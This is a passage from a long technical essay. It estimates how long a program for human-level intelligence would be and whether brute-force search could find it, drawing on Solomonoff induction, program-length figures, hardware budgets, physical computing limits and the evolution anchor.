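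A standard network is also limited to a fixed number of layers of computation per symbol, and a Transformer can look back over only a limited amount of text. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a straightforward imitation of many programs running for s steps would need a network about s layers deep and wide enough to represent the programs side by side. Shortcuts may reduce the depth when computations share patterns. Letting a model write out intermediate steps also gives it more sequential computation.

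Some researchers still search for short descriptions, but with a neural network. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) does this for ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids shown before and after a change. Each puzzle resembles a small program search, since a short program could carry out the change. The method needs no training on other data and uses a neural network to try to approximate the best possible compression. This aim comes from Solomonoff, but the training is not guaranteed to find the shortest description.

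### The dispute over deep learning and Solomonoff induction

The case for calling deep learning a less compute-intensive form of Solomonoff induction starts with the number of programs that compute each function. More programs compute a function if it fixes fewer of their bits, and Lucius argues that a network's parameters work in much the same way. Simple functions correspond to far more parameter settings than complicated ones, so training is more likely to end up at a simple function that fits the data.

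He calls this a deliberately simplified story, and the others in the discussion dispute the step from counting to training. Dmitry objects that gradient descent doesn't pick parameter settings at random. It can reach only solutions connected to the starting point by a series of small improvements, and the parity example shows that the simplest solution may not be among them. Kaarel adds that people often invent concepts by thinking about what concept they need, which is quite unlike making a sequence of small adjustments. Lucius accepts that what training can find matters a great deal, but replies to Kaarel that such methods of thinking may themselves be rules learned through many ordinary updates.

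*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) takes the comparison further. It treats a language model as a particular Turing machine, since even the model's random choices come from a deterministic number generator. That description is correct, but it also fits a pocket calculator, so the comparison has to rest on how the model predicts.

Good predictions are limited evidence that a neural network approximates Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a model can predict and compress well without giving each program of length l a weight of 2^(−l). Context tree weighting, for example, predicts very well on suitable data but covers only a tiny part of the possible programs. A better test would use data that a short program can generate but that have no visible statistical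 pattern, such as the digits of π.

There is also direct evidence that language models depart from the ideal. When the order of the data doesn't matter, as with coin flips, a predictor that follows the rules of probability can't expect its own forecast to change. If it gives heads a 60% chance now, its expected forecast for a later flip must also be 60%. Genewein and colleagues report that a study of leading language models found systematic violations of this rule. They reply that the theory predicts perfect behaviour only after perfect training. This is true, but it makes the theory hard to refute. They judge that the gap between such networks and Solomonoff induction is "still large today" and will never close completely.

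The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal is a coherent goal. In *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), he builds on Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument. A universal predictor should be computable and eventually learn every computable pattern, but no predictor can do both, because a program can use any computable predictor to generate a sequence that defeats it, as in the earlier argument about speed priors. Solomonoff's approach weakens the computability requirement to avoid this problem, but Sterkenburg considers this unsuccessful. He also questions the approach's value as an ideal for machine learning, where every method needs assumptions that help in some circumstances and hurt in others.

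This is a strong objection to claims of universality, but it matters less for human-level intelligence. To generate the sequence that defeats a particular network, a program has to contain the network or a recipe for training it. For a network with eight billion parameters, the program could be up to 128 billion bits long. People can't learn every computable pattern either. Li and Teng's result is more worrying in practice, because it allows failures on much simpler sequences.

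*From AGI to ASI* is a Google DeepMind paper with Hutter among its authors, so its assessment of AIXI is unlikely to be hostile. It says that algorithms can approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computation. But brute-force versions would need "very rapidly growing compute resources to achieve linear improvements in intelligence", so they are mainly of theoretical interest. The paper cites the context-tree agent of Veness and colleagues as a more sophisticated approach, but says that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive. It compares AIXI to thermodynamics, which sets limits for engines without explaining how to build one.

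The paper gives a more hopeful assessment of current methods. It describes training on internet text as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale, and it suggests adding explicit planning to obtain a general agent. On this view, nothing in the theory rules out extending current methods beyond human-level intelligence. It also acknowledges that these arguments are incomplete and inconclusive, and that universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

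The success of deep learning refutes one simple argument against the 2002 claim, namely that a program of billions of bits must be out of reach because there are so many candidates. But deep learning relies on gradients and a vast record of human work, both of which a brute-force agent lacks. In 2003, Rogers described a different mechanism from deep learning, an engine that found repeated patterns in its memory, and he wanted it to perform Solomonoff induction. If someone builds human-level AI from neural networks on silicon, his hardware estimate may turn out to be right even though his reason was wrong.

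## How long a program for human-level intelligence would be

A network with eight billion parameters takes up 128 billion bits, but the code that trains it can be millions of times shorter. Either could count as the program that a universal agent has to find, so estimates of l vary enormously, depending mainly on how much the program has to learn after it starts running.

### A lower limit for general predictors

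Theory gives a minimum length for very general learners. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a short program could learn to predict every sequence up to a high Kolmogorov complexity. In his sense, a predictor has learned a sequence once it stops making errors, however long that takes. He proved that no short program can do this:

1. Take any predictor p. As in the argument about speed priors, another program can run p and print a sequence that p gets entirely wrong.
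2. That program consists of p plus a short fixed routine. The complexity of the sequence therefore exceeds that of p by at most a constant.
3. If p learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, this sequence must have a complexity above n. So p itself must have at least about n bits.

A predictor of almost exactly that length exists. Legg's predictor has h built in, where h is the number of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have printed at least one bit more than the data so far. It then copies the next bit from one whose output matches that data. In Legg's encoding, h takes n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, which is about 1,021 bits for n = 1,000. The rest of the predictor has a fixed length.

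The theorem gives no useful minimum length for a human-level predictor, because people can't learn every simple sequence. A Python program of 60 characters, or 480 bits, can print pseudorandom bits that nobody could predict by looking at them. So in Python, the theorem's lower bound for a human-level predictor is at most about 480 bits. A very simple predictor can also learn some very complex sequences, such as a random string of a million bits that repeats forever.

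The sequences that only a long predictor can learn are also extremely slow to compute. Legg proved that one predictor of fixed length learns every sequence whose nth bit eventually takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. Any computable pattern people deal with surely falls within that limit. But after n bits of data, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. After 40 bits, a single prediction would take up to 2^82 steps, or about 5 × 10^24.

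Legg notes that his argument also works for measures of complexity that include computation time. Suppose a predictor learns everything that programs of up to n bits can generate at t steps per bit. It must either be about n bits long itself or take about t steps per prediction, so a very general predictor can't be both short and fast.

Legg also found a limit to what mathematics can prove about such predictors. Suppose there were a proof that a particular predictor can learn to predict every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits. A program could search through all proofs until it found one like this, then print the predictor. The program would need only some fixed code and a few dozen bits to specify the number one million, so it would be a short description of the predictor. But a predictor this powerful can't have a short description, so there can be no such proof. Legg estimates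 that these proofs become impossible above a complexity of around 1,000 bits, for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine. This doesn't rule out AIXItl, which needs a different kind of proof.

### The human genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome is 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The instructions for building a brain that can learn are probably far shorter, since the genome also contains the instructions for kidneys and skin, and there was little selection pressure to keep it short.

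How much of the genome is functional depends on the definition of "functional". Counting only DNA that natural selection has visibly preserved gives a little under a tenth, or about 600 million bits. Counting all DNA with measurable biochemical activity gives about four fifths, or five billion bits, but activity alone doesn't show that the exact sequence matters. The share relevant to the brain is harder to estimate because many of the same genes also work in other organs. As an illustration, a third of the smaller figure would be 200 million bits.

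These estimates are for a learner, not an adult mind. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so the genome has one bit for every 16,000 of them. The genome can't specify most of the connections individually, so growth, chance and years of experience have to determine the rest.

One objection is that a genome needs a cell to read it, much as a program needs a computer, and the cell's machinery also contains information. The genome encodes most of that machinery, so adding all of it would count a lot of information twice. But running the genome on a computer would also require a description of the starting cell, the conditions in the womb and the chemistry that turns genes into a body.

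The laws of chemistry may not take many bits to write down, but simulating the growth of a body from them would take an impractical amount of computation. A practical program would have to describe the brain's structure and learning rules directly. It would leave out the instructions for building other organs, such as the kidneys, but it might need extra code for processes that the genome leaves to chemistry. The genome is therefore good evidence that a learner needs far fewer bits than an adult brain contains, but only a rough guide to the length of a learner that runs on silicon.

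### Training code and weights

Software provides more exact figures, although none of the programs small enough to measure easily has human-level intelligence. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) trains and runs a small GPT-type language model in 200 lines of Python, with no additional libraries. Those lines include the network, the gradient calculation and the training loop. In the code, Karpathy calls this the complete algorithm and adds that "everything else is just efficiency".

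Shorter versions soon followed. Caruzzo's *attogpt* lists a 53-line version that fits into a 3,000-digit prime number, which can hold about 10,000 bits. Caruzzo's own version has 31 lines and 3,117 characters, or 24,936 bits at eight bits per character.

If Karpathy is right about efficiency, the core of a learner that could become a large language model takes less than 25,000 bits. That is plausible for the basic method, but nobody has trained a human-level system with 31 lines of Python. Today's leading models also rely on carefully chosen data, further training with rewards, and code that coordinates thousands of chips. Some of this only saves time, but some may be necessary for the models' abilities.

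A trained model is much longer, and almost all of its length is in the weights. In *chat gpt 2 in c*, Carlini runs GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about 3,000 bytes of C. The code that defines the network takes 600 of those bytes, and the program loads the weights from a separate file. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, which take about two billion bits at 16 bits each, compared with about 24,000 bits for the program.

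In a contest called Parameter Golf, participants had to predict web text as well as possible with a program of at most 16 megabytes, after at most ten minutes of training on eight H100 chips (OpenAI, *What Parameter Golf taught us*). The size limit covered both the training code and the compressed weights (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026, *Parameter Golf*).

According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, the organizers' example program has 47,642 bytes of training code (about 381,000 bits) and 15,815,847 bytes of weights (about 127 million bits). The weights are more than 300 times as long as the code, even after the program rounds most of them to one byte each and compresses the result.

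Some entries in the experimental part of the contest predicted text better than the example program within the same length limit. The best of them needed 1.12 bits to encode each byte, compared with 1.22 for the example program. So performance at a fixed length depends on how well people know how to use that length, and the shortest program for a given performance may be much shorter than any built so far.

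The size of a model's weights is only an upper limit on the length of its shortest description. *Kilobyte Models* (2026) describes networks that a computer can rebuild from a random seed and a short list of trained numbers. The seed determines a fixed random formula that turns the list into nearly all the weights. A list of 1,000 eight-bit numbers would take only 8,000 bits, though a few parameters that the formula can't produce have to be stored separately. The rebuilt network still takes as much computation to run as any other network of its size.

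The weights of a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters take up 16 trillion bits. But the training code, the data and the random seed are in principle enough to reproduce those weights exactly, so the weights' shortest description is no longer than these three together. The code is probably a tiny part of that total.

### Trading length for data and running time

The file compressor described in Bellard's *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* shows the tradeoff on a small scale. Its network learns to predict a text while compressing it. The decompressor starts with the same untrained network and makes the same updates after each symbol, so the file doesn't have to contain trained weights.

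Bellard's *NNCP* reports compressing a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 106,632,363 bytes, plus 628,955 for the program. The total is about a third of what gzip, an ordinary compression program, needs. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by this total, and Bellard's comes first. But compression took 2.8 days on an RTX 4090 graphics card, according to Bellard, and decompression takes about as long. Storing the trained weights would make the file longer, but the decompressor would not have to repeat the training.

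Similarly, one Parameter Golf entry kept adjusting its weights while predicting a document, using only passages that had already been scored. It could therefore learn things from the document that didn't fit into 16 megabytes.

People disagree about whether data should count towards a program's length. A commenter in *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* argues that the length of the program alone is irrelevant, because an intelligent program can learn from its surroundings, while the length of program and data together has no limit. The commenter also mentions interpreters, which can imitate any program described in their data. If no data counted towards length, a short interpreter given the right data would qualify as a program for human-level intelligence.

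A sensible rule is to count data that someone had to prepare especially for the agent, but not data it would receive anyway. A universal agent with a camera and internet access would receive the data from both anyway, so the relevant l is the length of the learner.

Levin search would also strongly favour the learner over the finished model, since a training run of 2^80 operations adds only 80 to l + log₂ t. If a 25,000-bit learner were good enough, its total would be 25,080, compared with 128 billion for the finished eight-billion-parameter model.

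However, a search has to train each learner it tests, and the budget of 2^80 operations from the first section is enough to test only one. Even if each test took only 2^40 operations, far too few to train a language model, the search could run just 2^40 tests. To succeed, the effective exponent would have to be no higher than 40/25,000, or 0.0016, whereas the lowest measured in the exhaustive searches was about 0.15. Many different learners would probably work, in which case the solution mass matters more than the length of any one of them.

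### If computation were free

With unlimited computation, a short program could probably reach any level of intelligence that a computer can achieve. Informal estimates of the length of AIXItl range from one page to about 300 lines of code. At 40 characters per line, 300 lines are 96,000 bits. The program also needs values for its limits on length and time, but even enormous values can add little to its length. The expression `10**10**100` takes 88 bits and stands for a number with more digits than there are atoms in the universe.

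Let L(T) be the length of the shortest program that reaches human-level intelligence with at most T operations. L(T) never increases as T grows, because any program that runs within a smaller limit also runs within a larger one. If T is unlimited, L(T) is probably below 100,000 bits. The 2002 claim depends on the value of L(T) when T is small enough for real computers, and no one knows that value.

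The length of AIXItl is therefore weak evidence that intelligence is simple in any practical sense. Finding AIXItl would also not be progress, since Hutter has already published it.

### The choice of programming language

All these lengths depend on the machine that runs the program. The counting program from the Levin search experiment, for example, was much longer in Python than in its purpose-built language. The context-tree agent of Veness and colleagues compiles to about three megabytes, or 24 million bits, but nearly all of that is mathematical libraries. The same agent would be far shorter on a machine with those libraries built in.

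The *invariance theorem* states that changing the universal machine changes the Kolmogorov complexity of any object by at most a constant. The constant is roughly the length of an interpreter, a program that lets one machine run the other's code. If an interpreter for language A takes 300 bits in language B, every program in A has a counterpart in B that is at most 300 bits longer.

An extra 300 bits make no noticeable difference to a model with trillions of bits, but they multiply the work of a blind search by 2^300, so a constant of a few hundred bits can determine whether the search has any chance of succeeding. Caruzzo's figure of 25,000 bits likewise depends on using a machine that already runs Python. On a machine with only a few basic instructions, the program would also have to include some version of Python's arithmetic, lists and functions.

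Someone who already knew a program for human-level intelligence could design a language with a single instruction for it, so that l would be one bit. In any language, fewer than 2^60 programs can have codes shorter than 60 bits, so giving short codes to some programs means giving longer ones to others. A language helps a search only if it gives short codes to the right programs, and choosing such a language takes information about which programs those are.

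*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes the choice of universal machine as a big open question with no answer in sight. A claim that the program for human-level intelligence is l bits long is therefore incomplete unless it names the language the program is written in. This matters most to anyone who hopes the program is short enough for a blind search to find.

### The estimates compared

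The last column of the table gives the highest effective exponent at which 2^40 tests would cover a program of the listed length. It ignores the computation each test needs, which is much greater for a learner that needs training. None of the software listed has demonstrated human-level intelligence, and the row for the brain uses the illustrative share from above.

| Program | Length in bits | What it still needs | Highest exponent for 2^40 tests |
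|---|---|---|---|
| Caruzzo's GPT training code | 25,000 | Python, data and training | 0.0016 |
| AIXItl, at 300 lines | 96,000 | an impossible amount of computation | 0.0004 |
| Parameter Golf example, code only | 381,000 | software libraries, data and training | 0.0001 |
| Parameter Golf example with weights | 127 million | software libraries | 3 × 10^(−7) |
| Genome, share for the brain | 200 million | a cell, a body and years of experience | 2 × 10^(−7) |
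| Genome, preserved by selection | 600 million | a cell and years of experience | 7 × 10^(−8) |
| Genome, complete | 6.2 billion | a cell and years of experience | 6 × 10^(−9) |
| Model with 8 billion parameters | 128 billion | a short program to run it | 3 × 10^(−10) |
| Model with a trillion parameters | 16 trillion | a short program to run it | 2.5 × 10^(−12) |

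## Hardware budgets, from today's clusters to physical limits

The allowance of 2^40 tests was only an example, and large computers can do far more. The largest AI training run with a published estimate took about 2^89 operations. But a blind search must double its computation to reach programs one bit longer, so even a computer made of the whole observable universe could not have searched beyond programs of about 399 bits, the length of 50 characters of text.

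### Today's hardware in bits

Each factor of ten in a search budget adds 3.32 bits and a factor of five adds 2.32, so 5 × 10^26 operations amount to 2.32 + 26 × 3.32, or about 88.7 bits.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and models, gives this estimate for the training of Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In September 2026 Epoch still listed that training run as the largest known. It was also the largest known a year earlier, when RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10^27 operations before June 2027. Companies often keep the amounts secret, so newer models may well have used more operations, and ten times as many would add 3.3 bits.

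A whole data centre has a somewhat larger budget. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Prometheus site had the computing power of about 760,000 Nvidia H100 chips in May 2026, and a site with 1.1 million was due in July. At full speed, an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on eight-bit numbers. A million of them could perform about 6.2 × 10^28 operations in a year, or 95.7 bits. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts worldwide sales of AI chips through 2025 at the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s. Together, they would have a budget of 100 bits a year. Real programs don't run at full speed, but running at half speed reduces the budget by only one bit.

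These budgets are growing quickly by normal standards. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which adds 1.7 bits a year. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, or 2.3 bits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose 17-fold, or four bits, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. At 2.3 bits a year, a blind search can extend the programs it covers by one character every three and a half years.

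The original claim dates from when computers were much less powerful. Rogers's 533 MHz computer ran about 1.7 × 10^16 clock cycles in a year, or 54 bits. A million H100s have a yearly budget about 42 bits larger. So 23 years of progress and the move from one desktop computer to one of the world's largest data centres would let a blind search reach programs about five characters longer.

### Bitcoin as a brute-force search

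The Bitcoin network already runs a blind search on an enormous scale. To add a block of transactions to the public record, miners keep changing a number in the block and recomputing the block's hash, a 256-bit number derived from its contents, until the hash falls below a target. Miners can't use a near miss to choose which number to try next.

BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives the Bitcoin network's rate from 27 November 2026 as 1,038.6 exahashes per second, or about 10^21 hashes per second. The network aims for one block every ten minutes, so a block takes about 6.2 × 10^23 hashes on average, or 2^79. In a year the network computes 3.3 × 10^28 hashes, or 2^94.7. If testing a program took no longer than computing a hash, the same rate would be enough to test every 94-bit program in a year. Such a program is slightly less than 12 characters long.

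Bitcoin mining can also be used to estimate the price of brute force. The miner who finds a block earns 3.125 bitcoins, worth about $187,000 at the end of November 2026. Because miners compete for this reward, it is a rough guide to the cost of the 2^79 hashes needed, on average, to find a block. At the same price per hash, 2^100 hashes would cost about $380 billion and 2^110 about $390 trillion, roughly three times what the world economy produces in a year.

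Testing programs would take far more resources than this. Mining chips are efficient because they compute only one function, whereas a program search needs chips that can run any program, and it has to run each candidate for longer than a hash takes.

### The exponent these budgets require

The feasibility condition from the first section, cl + log₂ k ≤ log₂ B, also gives the highest effective exponent that a budget allows:

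c ≤ (log₂ B − log₂ k) / l

If each test took only one operation, the 2^88.7 operations used to train Grok 4 would allow an exponent of 0.0089 for a 10,000-bit learner and 0.000089 for a million-bit program. The superoptimizer has the lowest exponent of the exhaustive searches, 0.15, which is about 17 times too high for the learner and 1,700 times too high for the longer program.

Counting the compute needed to test each candidate makes this much worse. If each candidate has to train for 2^80 operations, only 8.7 bits remain for the search, enough for about 410 candidates. The exponent for the 10,000-bit learner then has to be below 0.0009.

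A better schedule can test many more candidates. Suppose the search starts with 2^20 learners, about a million, and trains each for 2^60 operations. It drops the worse half, trains the others for twice as long, and repeats this until a single learner has trained for 2^80 operations. Each of the 21 rounds takes 2^80 operations in total, so the whole search takes about 2^84.4 operations and fits the budget easily.

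Starting with 2^70 learners would take 71 rounds and about 2^86 operations, which also fits the budget. But each learner would get only about a thousand operations in the first round, far too few to show any ability to learn. The method works only if the eventual winner is in the better half in every round, so a learner that starts slowly would be eliminated early. Even if all 70 bits were usable, the exponent for the 10,000-bit learner would have to be 0.007 or lower.

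AI companies do something similar when they try out ideas on small models before a large training run. Epoch has estimated that most of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. The 89 bits for a final run therefore leave out the experiments that made it possible and the knowledge researchers used to choose those experiments.

### Limits set by physics

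Better hardware can't increase the budget indefinitely. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information turns at least

k_B · T · ln 2

of energy into heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^(−23) joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this is 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules. A power supply of one gigawatt delivers 3.2 × 10^16 joules in a year, which is enough for 1.1 × 10^37 erasures, or 2^123.

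Today's chips are far from this limit. Epoch lists a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and an electrical capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. That comes to about 8 × 10^(−13) joules per operation, or 2^28 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. But an arithmetic operation on an ordinary chip erases many bits. If it erases 250, for example, the possible improvement is only a factor of about 2^20.

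Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. In principle, a computer could run a candidate, copy the result and then reverse the computation, erasing very little. Nobody has built such a computer on a useful scale.

A limit that covers these computers too comes from quantum mechanics. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, starts from a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which states that a system with energy E can perform at most

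2E / (πħ)

operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10^(−34) joule-seconds. If all the energy in one kilogram of matter went into computing, E would be 9 × 10^16 joules and the limit about 5 × 10^50 operations per second.

Lloyd then applies the theorem to everything within the distance light could have travelled since the Big Bang. This region has a volume of roughly (ct)³, where c is now the speed of light and t the age of the universe. If its density is ρ, it contains energy of about ρc² · (ct)³. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total:

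ρ · c^5 · t^4 / ħ

With a density of 10^(−27) kilograms per cubic metre and an age of ten billion years, this is a little over 10^119 operations. Lloyd gives about 10^120 because he works only in orders of magnitude. The base-2 logarithm of Lloyd's figure gives a budget of about 399 bits, and an error by a factor of ten would change it by just over three bits. The memory available for the computation is at most 10^90 bits, unless gravity can also store information.

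For comparison, Lloyd estimated, using figures from around 2001, that all the computers in the world had performed at most 10^31 operations in two years. That is about 2^103 operations, or 103 bits. He deliberately erred on the high side, and he counted elementary logical operations, assuming 100,000 per clock cycle.

Waiting longer doesn't help much either. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, found that the expansion of the universe, if it keeps accelerating, limits the total computation any future civilization could carry out. Their limit is comparable to Lloyd's figure for the past. If the two were equal, using the entire future as well as the past would double the available computation, adding one bit to the length of the programs a brute-force search could cover.

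The table lists these budgets with the highest exponents they allow, if a test takes only one operation, hash or bit erasure.

| Budget | Size | Bits | Highest exponent for 10,000 bits | Highest exponent for a million bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers's computer, one year | 1.7 × 10^16 clock cycles | 54 | 0.0054 | 0.000054 |
| Grok 4's training run | 5 × 10^26 operations | 89 | 0.0089 | 0.000089 |
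| Bitcoin network, one year | 3.3 × 10^28 hashes | 95 | 0.0095 | 0.000095 |
| A million H100s, one year | 6.2 × 10^28 operations | 96 | 0.0096 | 0.000096 |
| All AI chips sold through 2025, one year | 1.3 × 10^30 operations | 100 | 0.010 | 0.00010 |
| One gigawatt for a year at Landauer's limit | 1.1 × 10^37 erasures | 123 | 0.012 | 0.00012 |
| Observable universe to date | 10^120 operations | 399 | 0.040 | 0.00040 |

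The universe could have performed about 2 × 10^93 times as many operations as Grok 4's training run, yet it allows an exponent only 4.5 times as high. With that budget, Levin search could find the 288-bit Python loop for trial division, but not a program twice as long. A quantum search could reach about 800 bits. So if a program for human-level intelligence has even 10,000 bits, whether a search can find it depends on how many candidates the search can avoid testing, and hardly at all on the hardware.

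### What evolution spent

One search, evolution, did produce human-level intelligence. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it took, as part of a draft report forecasting when AI would transform the world. The report based its forecast on several comparisons with biology, which became known as biological anchors. The evolution anchor was the largest.

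Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes Cotra's calculation. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, and that the average animal had a nervous system like a nematode's (a tiny worm). She put their combined computation at 10^25 operations per second, or about 10,000 per animal. Over roughly a billion years, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 operations. This is about 2^136, or 136 bits.

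The worms account for most of this estimate because there are so many of them. Cotra estimated that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, so seven billion people perform 7 × 10^24 per second, slightly less than the worms. But there have been this many people for only a tiny part of the billion years.

If training runs kept growing fivefold each year from Grok 4's level, they would reach 10^41 operations in about 20 years. The energy supply would probably limit this growth first. Even if each operation erased just one bit and the hardware worked at Landauer's limit, 10^41 operations would take 2.9 × 10^20 joules, about half the energy that humanity uses in a year.

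Sempere objects that Cotra counted only the computation in nervous systems, when repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' environment. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, collects this and other criticisms. Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would raise the total to about 10^60 operations, or 199 bits. This is surely far more detail than necessary, but nobody knows how much could be left out.

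Ahuja and Schmidt also calculated upper limits from the energy Earth receives from the Sun. They got 6 × 10^40 operations using the brain's efficiency at turning energy into computation, and 2 × 10^40 using the whole body's lower efficiency. Both are slightly below Cotra's estimate. However, they published this as an unpolished draft, and a simple check gives a much higher figure. Earth receives about 5 × 10^33 joules of sunlight in a billion years. A brain that uses 20 watts for 10^15 operations per second would turn this into about 3 × 10^47 operations. Their figures can therefore include only a tiny part of the sunlight, and they are upper limits only if that part is large enough.

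Jennifer Lin, also in the collection, criticized the estimate for leaving out the search for a suitable space of architectures, which resembles choosing a programming language. Evolution worked with a chemistry in which small changes to DNA often produce animals that still function, and an engineer would first have to find a representation in which small changes produce working designs as often.

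### Selection effects and Yudkowsky's objection

Evolution may also have been lucky, as Kosoy argued in defence of her conjecture. If only one planet in 2^k produced human-level intelligence, repeating the search would be expected to take 2^k times as much computation as it took on Earth, or k more bits. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Ege Erdil's correction for this could raise the total to as much as 10^47 operations, which adds 20 bits.

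Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the problem in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Since observers exist only where intelligence evolved, its presence on Earth is weak evidence of how common it is. Octopuses are better evidence. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses had at most a very simple nervous system, and people would presumably exist even if octopuses had never become clever. This suggests that evolution can reach at least the intelligence of an octopus without extreme luck, but it leaves open how hard the last steps to human intelligence were.

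The observable universe has something like 10^22 stars. If Earth were the only success among that many planets, luck would account for 73 bits, bringing the total to 209 bits.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to discard biological anchors altogether, in a dispute with Cotra that Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviews. He argued that engineers will build general intelligence by methods that use computation quite differently from brains or evolution, so there is no reason to expect the amounts to match. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, replied that the method is useful for setting limits on when such AI might arrive, even if it can't give a date. Cotra's headline date was around the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* no longer considered plausible by 2026.

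The failed date is weak evidence against the evolution anchor, which was only one of several weighted guesses behind it. Yudkowsky is right that an engineer might need far fewer than 10^41 operations. But that engineer would need more information than evolution had about where good designs lie, and a blind search has none. Evolution is useful as a worked example for the effective exponent, not as a forecast.

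### Why evolution was not blind

Natural selection has visibly preserved about 600 million bits of the human genome. Evolution had a total of 136 bits of computation, so its effective exponent was at most 136 divided by 600 million, or about 2.3 × 10^(−7).

The exponent is slightly lower if it counts only the number of tests and not the operations in each. Suppose the average animal lived for a week, or about 6 × 10^5 seconds. Its nervous system would have performed 6 × 10^9 operations in its lifetime, and about 1.7 × 10^31 animals would have lived. Counting each animal as one test gives about 2^104 tests of about 2^32 operations each, and an exponent of 104 divided by 600 million, or 1.7 × 10^(−7). The superoptimizer's exponent was almost a million times as high.

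A low exponent alone doesn't prove that a search had feedback, since the blind search for the 1,000-bit program with 950 free bits also had one. For evolution to have been blind in this way, about one random genome in 2^104 would have to produce a human-level animal, which is not remotely plausible. If one random stretch of DNA in a trillion encoded a working version of some necessary protein, getting three such proteins by chance would take about 2^120 tries, more than the number of animals that have ever lived. The human genome has about 20,000 genes for proteins.

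Evolution worked because it preserved earlier gains. If the better of two offspring survives, selection supplies at most one bit of information per generation. At about 0.6 bits per generation and an average generation of one year, selection could in principle accumulate 600 million bits in a billion years.

Single-celled life had been evolving for some three billion years before the first neurons, and it had already produced DNA, proteins and the machinery of the cell. Cotra's estimate counts only nervous systems, so it leaves out this earlier evolution. An engineer who repeated the search from the first worm would have to supply what it produced.

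Evolution is therefore strong evidence that a search can find human-level intelligence within a budget of roughly 136 to 200 bits, if luck played only a small part. It does not support brute force, because evolution needed a world that rewarded partial success and a long series of designs that each worked well enough to reproduce.

### Finding an agent and running it

Running an intelligent program takes far less computation than finding one. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith concluded that, with the right software, 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain's performance. He thought it unlikely that a computer would need more than 10^21.

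A single H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second, so by Carlsmith's main estimate it has enough arithmetic speed for one brain. Memory may be the tighter constraint. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take 100 terabytes, the combined memory of 1,250 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. That many H100s would still be a small part of a modern data centre.

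At 10^15 operations per second, a year of thinking takes 3 × 10^22 operations, or about 2^75. Thirty years of learning take about 2^80, so the 2^80 operations allotted to training each candidate are reasonable if it learns as efficiently as a person. If the brain needed 10^21 operations per second instead, thirty years would take about 2^100, and a million H100s would need 15 years to train a single candidate.

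Evolution's 10^41 operations equal about 3 × 10^18 years of thinking at 10^15 operations per second. But an engineer has to find a suitable program only once and can then copy it as often as necessary, so human-level intelligence could run on quite ordinary silicon even if finding it took the largest computers ever built.

AIXItl lacks this advantage because it needs t · 2^l computation for every decision. Suppose all programs of at most 40 bits qualified, and each performed 10^15 operations per decision, roughly the computation in a second of human thought. A million H100s would then need more than six days for each decision. Between searches, Goertzel's simpler design would need only enough computation to run its installed program.
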